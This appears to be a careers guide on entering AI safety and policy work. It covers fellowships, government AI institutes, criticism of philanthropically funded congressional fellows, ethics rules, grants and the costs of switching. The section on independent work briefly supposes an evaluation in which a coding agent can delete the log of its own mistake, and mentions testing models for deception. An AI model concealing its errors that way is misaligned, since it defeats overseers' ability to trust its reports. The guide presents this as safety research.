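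The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses one of the broader definitions. It says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles, but it doesn't say how many alumni it counted or separate government jobs from think-tank ones. In a job advert, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 to follow in 2026. If 80 had finished, over 90% would be at least 73 people, but some may still have been in their placements.

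The rate was higher when Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* assessed the programme for donors, as every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. A small decline is unsurprising as the number of alumni grows. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge still thought it too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. As with research fellowships, some fellows would have found another route into policy work.

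A fellow who wants to stay also needs an office with a vacancy. The party that controls the House hires most of the committee staff who know about AI, so if control changes, the office likely to hire a fellow can disappear, along with its senior staff.

### Research fellowships in policy

Fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and RAND research policy questions, often for officials to read, and usually don't work in a government office. A lawyer might study how to make AI companies liable for accidents, and an engineer might work out how inspectors could check what a data centre is computing.

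GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* runs from 18 January to 9 April and pays $21,000, or about $7,000 a month. Fellows work in GovAI's Washington office. GovAI doesn't sponsor visas for the fellowship, so fellows need the right to work in the United States, but they don't need to be citizens. The fellowship is therefore a more realistic choice than most federal posts for an Indian or British engineer with a suitable American work permit.

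IAPS, a think tank in Washington, ran a three-month fellowship in the summer of 2026. Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists stipends of $15,000 for fellows and $22,000 for senior fellows. It also lists 5,600 applicants for 29 places in 2025, or about 190 for each place. But the database's own check only partly confirmed the entry, so the odds may be quite different.

RAND is a much larger research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government. It has run its own technology and security policy fellowship, takes Horizon fellows and, according to the same database entry, has hired people from IAPS. A researcher there can get to know officials as clients without taking a government job.

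Someone who wants to keep their job could consider the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, which is part-time, pays $5,000 and runs from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027. Each fellow meets decision makers and finds allies to try to get one policy idea adopted. This is closer than writing a paper to what the employers in the MATS interviews wanted, because fellows learn why officials reject an idea.

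An engineer learns less about how an agency makes decisions from three months of research than from a placement, so one who wants to work in government may need a placement afterwards. In Clay's dataset of fellowship alumni, 12 of the 118 people from GovAI went on to another fellowship.

### Brussels and the Talos fellowship

The Talos Network runs a fellowship for people who want to work on European AI policy. The fellowship has usually begun with about eight weeks of part-time online study, followed by a week of meetings in Brussels. Some fellows then take a placement of roughly four to six months with a stipend from Talos, while others get help applying for jobs. Placement hosts have mostly been think tanks, such as The Future Society, rather than EU institutions.

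A Talos fellow therefore learns about the European Commission largely from outside. In Clay's dataset, 12 of 62 people from Talos (19%) later did another fellowship, almost twice the share from GovAI. The placement may be too short to lead to a permanent job, or Talos may take people earlier in their careers, when a second fellowship is a reasonable next step.

### Applying directly to government bodies

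An engineer can also skip fellowships and apply to technical bodies that governments have set up. Staff at these bodies work for the government from the start and see how it uses their results.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, with senior posts at the higher end. It can consider people of many nationalities, but everyone has to pass basic security checks. Some posts need a higher clearance, which normally requires several years of residence in Britain, so a foreign engineer would do well to ask which level a post requires before preparing for the tests.

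The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. As with most federal employers, non-citizens have little chance of a permanent post there, and it can't match the pay at the companies whose models it tests. The Commerce Department has hosted Horizon fellows, so a Horizon placement may be another way in.

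The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has hired many of its technology specialists on fixed-term contracts that are generally open only to EU citizens. Basic pay has started at roughly €4,000 a month, plus allowances, and staff pay EU tax on it instead of national income tax. The citizenship rule helps explain why Barnes's respondents had trouble finding Europeans who know about AI. A French or Polish engineer faces much less competition for these posts than for a job at an AI company in San Francisco, where employers recruit worldwide.

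### Criticism of privately funded staff

In 2023, Politico journalist Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon described the fellows as close to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

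The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in 2025 with *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article noted that one Horizon fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Many effective altruists favour such controls. Both fellows received offers to stay in government.

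Senator Jim Banks also hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the arrangement was a conflict of interest and that fellows shouldn't work on policies their funders have a stake in. He described it as the AI industry putting its own people into Congress to write the rules for AI.

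Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their ideology and leaves their work entirely to the host. Its founder had given The Chronicle of Philanthropy a similar answer in 2023. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon said that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

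The party count is evidence against partisanship, but it doesn't rule out that fellows influence policy, since members of both parties can support export controls. The examples don't prove that fellows have this influence. A senator who already wants tighter controls has good reason to ask for a fellow who understands chips, so the senator's position may have led to the placement. A researcher could test this by comparing bills from offices that hosted a fellow with bills from offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

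A donor can influence who enters government, even without any ideological test, by choosing which kinds of expertise to pay for. If philanthropists fund specialists in catastrophic AI risk and nobody funds specialists in, say, how AI affects wages, Congress will hear more about catastrophe. Horizon's funding is also fairly concentrated. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, tax filings show $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%.

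The critics disagree about whom the funders' influence helps. Stretton thinks it serves the AI industry. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made nearly the opposite complaint about effective altruist donors in November 2025. He argued that public distrust of AI was "manufactured", and cited research that traced hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation or a moratorium to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz (Fortune, 2025). His complaint was about the whole network rather than Horizon in particular, but it could still make some officials wary of applicants with that background. Eight months later, however, Horizon was recruiting for offices in the same administration.

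One remedy would be for Congress to pay for its own experts. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress independent technical advice from 1974 until Republicans closed it in 1995. Moran notes that six of the largest technology companies now employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Without placement fellows, many offices would probably rely more on those lobbyists. Representative Nathaniel Moran is trying a smaller version of the remedy by recruiting an AI fellow to his staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

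### Rules for people who come from AI companies

An engineer from an AI company may have a conflict of interest if they still own its shares, have a partner who works there or hope to return. TechCongress makes each fellow sign a statement that they have no such conflict. It asks about past, present and future activities, paid or unpaid, and its rules also cover the finances of a partner or dependants. Fellows must also follow House and Senate rules on gifts and on payments for speeches and articles, and may have to disclose their finances.

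The executive branch has stricter rules. A criminal law bars officials from working on a matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse. The law also covers people on loan to an agency from a non-profit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows the non-profit to keep paying them. A separate ethics rule generally bars new officials for a year from working on matters involving a former employer, unless the agency gives permission.

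Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI with $600,000 in shares and joins the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models. The engineer couldn't test an OpenAI model without selling the shares or getting a waiver, and might have to avoid working on a rival's model if the result could affect OpenAI's value. The one-year rule could still apply to OpenAI's models after the engineer sold the shares. British civil servants and Commission staff also have to declare such interests.

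These rules mainly concern an official's own money and employers. They don't stop a philanthropist from paying for a fellow who shares the philanthropist's views, so they wouldn't satisfy Stretton. The practical danger for an engineer is accepting a post and then finding that the rules forbid the work the office wanted done. The engineer can usually find out from the agency's ethics officials whether that will happen before leaving their current job.

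## Independent work, transition grants and the cost of switching

Some people leave industry without a post, placement or fellowship lined up. Others work on AI safety in the evenings and resign once they have work to show. They run experiments, write software, consult or found organisations, and live on savings, a partner's income or grants.

### What people do without an employer

Testing an existing AI model is one of the cheapest ways to start. An engineer could write 200 tasks in which a coding agent makes a mistake and can delete the log that records it, then test several models on them and publish the code and results. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants* describes 77 early grants that averaged about $650. Most paid for computing power or access to models, which people used to run evaluations, train small models and repeat published safety experiments.

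A project on a more original question needn't cost much more. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many newcomers to the field, gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent processors for a first technical safety project. Clymer had previously worked in fieldbuilding and communications. Clymer studied whether reward models, which score other models' answers during training, learn to judge how well an answer follows instructions. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that reward models don't learn this by default and instead tend to favour answers that resemble text from the internet.

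Contributing to open-source software suits people who work alone, because other people check their work. An engineer might write a new test for Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation library. Maintainers of such a library read each proposed change and can ask for corrections before accepting it. An employer can later read the exchange and see how the engineer responded to criticism.

People with experience in operations, law or communications can work as consultants. Some applicants in the 2026 interview study set up consultancies or paid services after months of unsuccessful applications. Volunteering doesn't always help people get into the field. One experienced professional in the study tried it and still found it hard to get in.

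Founding an organisation is the most ambitious option. Jen Baik's *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler* gives the example of Scott W., a principal product manager at Amazon who went through an accelerator called Seldon Lab and founded Luthien Research, which works on AI security. Other programmes for founders include Catalyze Impact and the Constellation Incubator. People can explore founding while they look for a job, as a late-career professional recounts doing through Catalyze Impact in *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*.

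### What employers accept as proof, and where the route fails

In August 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a research engineer on its main safety team (*Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, 2026). The job requires three years in software development or machine learning and experience working with research teams. DeepMind accepts practical experience in place of a degree, and prefers people who have contributed to safety research on frontier models and have trained large models themselves.

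Many industry engineers already have the three years and can do some safety research alone. Experience with a research team is harder to get when working alone, and training a large model costs far more than most individuals can afford. A project with two or three established researchers would therefore help an applicant more than a solo project of the same quality, and would also give them a reference.

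Independent research sometimes leads to a job. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's internal activity into simpler parts, and found parts that people could interpret. Anthropic published similar research soon afterwards. Linch Zhang, who worked at the fund, believes Anthropic then hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area. Anthropic could judge their work easily because its own staff were studying the same problem.

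Zhang chose this grant as a highlight, so it isn't typical. A senior safety researcher told Zhang that Anthropic's version was much more valuable because it gave others enough evidence to build on. An independent researcher can reach a correct result early and still lose much of the credit to a company with more computing power.

A commenter on Baik's post, whose organisation had recently turned down exceptionally talented and persistent candidates, recommended volunteering as a first step. The commenter thought many such people could do great work unpaid. Unpaid work may be good for the field, but it only suits people who can afford it. One applicant in the interview study built evaluation tools at night and at weekends for no pay.

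Working without a mentor can waste months. Suppose an engineer spends ten weeks on a test for deception in AI models, and every model passes. A mentor might have noticed in the first week that the questions closely resembled a published test, which the models had probably seen in training. Without a mentor, the engineer would learn this only after publishing, if a reader pointed it out.

Lack of income is the other common problem. Even people already doing research full-time can be borderline cases when they apply for another six months' pay. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a lightly fictionalised list of applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a request for a six-month stipend to continue independent research, partly on detecting deception.

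### What a switch can cost

In summer 2026, MATS paid fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks. Pay for the DeepMind post starts at $174,000 a year, or about $40,000 for 12 weeks (174,000 × 12/52). An engineer who gave up that salary for the fellowship would lose about $25,000 before tax.

Salary is only part of the cost. Suppose the engineer also gives up a 15% bonus (DeepMind's target) and $60,000 a year in shares, pays $2,000 a month to replace the employer's health insurance, and goes four months without income after the fellowship while looking for a job. The figures for shares, insurance and the length of the search are assumptions.

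| | 12-week fellowship | Four-month search |
|---|---|---|
| Lost salary | $40,200 | $58,000 |
| Lost bonus | $6,000 | $8,700 |
| Lost shares | $13,800 | $20,000 |
| Health insurance | $5,500 | $8,000 |
| Stipend | −$15,000 | $0 |
| Total cost | $50,500 | $94,700 |

The switch costs about $145,000, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the job search. Anyone who can do most of the search while still employed, or take unpaid leave with the right to return, avoids the largest part of the cost.

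The free housing at MATS saves about $6,900 for someone who can give up a $2,500-a-month flat, but nothing for someone whose family stays at home and still has a mortgage to pay.

Much of the $145,000 loss is money the household would have saved, so the engineer doesn't need that much in the bank. If the household spends $7,000 a month before health insurance, it needs about $61,000 for the whole period, including insurance. After the stipend, about $46,000 has to come from savings, a partner's pay or a grant.

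The new salary may matter more than any of this. If the engineer joins DeepMind on the same pay, the only loss is the one-time cost of switching. If the engineer joins a non-profit that pays $120,000, the pay cut of $54,000 a year will add up to more than that cost within three years.

### Transition grants

BlueDot's Career Transition Grants are for people who want to move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has made 84 of them, worth $5.3 million in total. That is an average of about $63,000, which would cover the $46,000 in the example.

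Applicants need evidence that they have already started, such as recent research or policy work, or strong achievements in a related field. They don't need to have taken a BlueDot course or settled on one job. BlueDot may ask for a work sample or contact a referee, and it interviews selected applicants.

Recipients of a BlueDot grant can't have even a part-time job during the grant. They send BlueDot weekly updates and have regular check-ins, so they get some of the feedback that independent researchers usually lack. If they find a full-time job, they return any unspent money. BlueDot generally doesn't pay for degrees, and it can't send money to 23 countries, including India and China.

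People who need less than $20,000 can apply for one of BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, which cover living costs, computing power, travel and events. BlueDot has made 1,359 of these, averaging about $3,200. An employed engineer could use one to pay for a first experiment before deciding whether to resign. BlueDot's *Grants* page also lists Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000, which fund a new organisation's first 6 to 12 months. BlueDot has made 19 of them.

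The other large source is Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which is open to people in any country. It pays for degrees, unpaid internships, independent study and time to explore careers. One of its examples of a suitable applicant is a software engineer who wants three months to gain certificates in information security. Coefficient Giving looks for people who can't get enough money elsewhere, whereas BlueDot asks only how its money would improve the plan. Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* reports that the programme spent $6.7 million from 2022 to 2024, before the funder changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

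Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to change careers. A grant paid for a summer of study and a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and joined the AI Security Institute, where she now looks for signs of misalignment in frontier models.

Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software start-up, got a grant for three to six months. An internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, came up during the grant and led to a full-time job. Cai thinks the move would have taken several months longer without the money. Coefficient Giving picked Cai as an example, so the case doesn't show how most recipients fare. But Cai's estimate makes it plausible that a grant can speed up a move someone would have made anyway.

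In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks but still make the final decisions itself. Applying to both gives an applicant less of a second chance when they evaluate applications together.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to be another option, but in August 2026 its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were shutting it down to spend their time on other work. The manager who wrote the announcement had also found that grants to individuals were legally complicated for the charity that hosted the fund.

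The fund published more about its decisions than BlueDot or Coefficient Giving has. Between May 2023 and March 2024 it accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19%. Excluding applications it rejected without a full review, it accepted 24%. These figures cover projects and organisations as well as career changes. Its standard changed with how much money it had, so an application that failed in September 2023, when money was shortest, might have succeeded six months later. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time.

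Up to three-quarters of the fund's remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new system for several donors to fund projects together. Individuals can receive grants from it. Its first round is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million, and new rounds are planned about every three months. The rest of the money will go to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched with about $1 million. That $1 million would pay for about 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000, though the new fund is trying to raise much more.

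| Grant | Amount | Time to a decision | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | Not published |
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks | Not published |
| Coefficient Giving, career transitions | Depends on the plan | 6 weeks (target) | Not published |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | Varied | Median 29 days in 2022–23 | 19% in 2023–24 |
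| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | No target yet | None yet |

EA Funds believes the field has plenty of programmes for developing people but too few for starting organisations, so someone who wants money to study will probably do better applying to BlueDot or Coefficient Giving.

### Who keeps going and who gives up

Of the 18 applicants in the interview study, three had won transition grants or paid fellowships. Seven felt that continuing was no longer sustainable. Five had turned to building their own projects, and three were considering it. These groups may overlap, and because of how the study recruited people, the numbers don't measure how often career changers in general succeed or give up.

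At least three applicants had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three said they could afford the change but knew others who couldn't. One person who had switched successfully thought transition grants were a good idea but found them unclear and hard to navigate from outside.

People who had been through transition programmes said that many others in their groups, including some with long experience in technology, business and finance, had concluded the field wasn't open to them. One interviewee spoke of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Some leaders of programmes meant to bring people into the field had advised applicants to look elsewhere.

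That advice may have been kind, because someone who hears after two months that they are unlikely to find a job loses far less than someone who works it out after a year. A career changer can also set a limit before resigning, such as stopping when savings fall to $30,000 or if no established researcher wants to work with them after six months. BlueDot asks grant applicants to plan similar decision points.

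Some of the five builders registered companies or offered paid services. Others stopped applying and found that they could finally start contributing by working on their own projects and talking to people.

### Jen Baik's move from Google

Jen Baik, who urged people laid off by Meta to consider AI safety, worked at Google as a product operations manager until 2025. She already knew the community, having joined effective altruism groups in Chicago and New York in 2021 and later helped lead one for employees of Google's parent company.

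Coefficient Giving gave her $12,300 for February to April 2026, or $4,100 a month. She used the time to run the effective altruism group in San Francisco, host social events and do unpaid operations work for an AI security accelerator. When the grant ended, she applied to Coefficient Giving again and to another fund. The other fund then announced that it didn't have enough staff to handle applications.

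While she waited, Baik asked for donations to cover four months' living costs, as she explains in *Fund an AIS Community/Field Builder*. She had savings from her years in technology, but thought that if she had to live on them, she would end up looking for an ordinary job and doing only the minimum for her projects. She planned to spend half her time on the San Francisco group, 30% on career coaching and 20% on a campaign for parents worried about AI.

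The coaching grew out of the post she wrote for laid-off workers on 22 May. Within 24 hours, 27 people had booked calls. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*, Baik's account of what followed, says that she had expected people who already understood the risks and needed help with their next step, but many needed an introduction to the whole field. Some who had worked in trust and safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content on online platforms, assumed that AI safety meant much the same thing.

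By early June Baik had held about 11 of the 27 calls, and some people hadn't turned up. She chose two people for regular coaching. By July, at least five people had applied to BlueDot's courses because of her post, one mid-career programme lead had won a place on a security residency, and an operations candidate had reached the late stages of a hiring process. Nobody knows how many of them would have got as far without her.

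Baik gave her next job as "TBD" in her list of people who had left technology for AI safety. Her case shows how useful work can begin quickly while income stays uncertain. Three months' funding barely covers starting a project and waiting for a decision on the next grant.

### Whether the field needs more founders

Ryan Kidd of MATS would like more people to follow the five builders. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he argues that researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than founders do, so people who could build organisations become researchers instead. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he founds and runs organisations himself.

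Kidd considers what it would take for the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years. He estimates that the number of researchers grows by 25% a year, which would make the field only about six times larger in that time (1.25^8 ≈ 6). Growing tenfold would require about 33% a year, and a hundredfold about 78%. He thinks founders can help close the gap because a new organisation or training programme can employ or train many people.

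EA Funds adds that donations from people who have grown rich from AI may soon exceed what existing organisations can use. Potential founders have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and a reliable first grant could persuade more of them to try. EA Funds is raising money to make such grants, so it has a stake in this argument.

A commenter whom Kidd credited with long experience at the Long-Term Future Fund agreed that more people should found organisations but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. The commenter argued that large existing organisations can take more people if the aim is just to employ them. The commenter also thought founders needed an unusually good understanding of the problem, because the field has no market to correct them and a safety organisation with a useless plan can continue for as long as donors believe in it.

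Having customers can make things worse if serving them helps make AI more capable. The commenter expected many young founders to end up doing this by building training environments, the simulated tasks on which AI companies train their models. Kidd knew of only two companies building them, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. The commenter replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and that many more companies would enter it.

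One person in the interview study worried that encouraging founders would produce many disconnected efforts when promising projects needed help to grow. But the same person added that trying many things at once may be the best strategy available, because nobody has a guaranteed way to make AI go well.

This reply is more convincing for a funder than for a founder. Suppose each new project has a 5% chance of great success. A fund that backs 40 of them has about an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^40), but each founder still has only a 5% chance and may have given up a good salary for it. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing.

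Founding an organisation is probably more likely to work for someone who has seen a specific need and already knows how to meet it. For example, a person who has run compliance audits at a bank could start a firm to audit AI companies, with a co-founder who understands the models. Someone who founds an organisation mainly because employers didn't reply may find raising money no easier than getting hired. Applicants in the interview study met many of the same obstacles in applying for grants as in applying for jobs.
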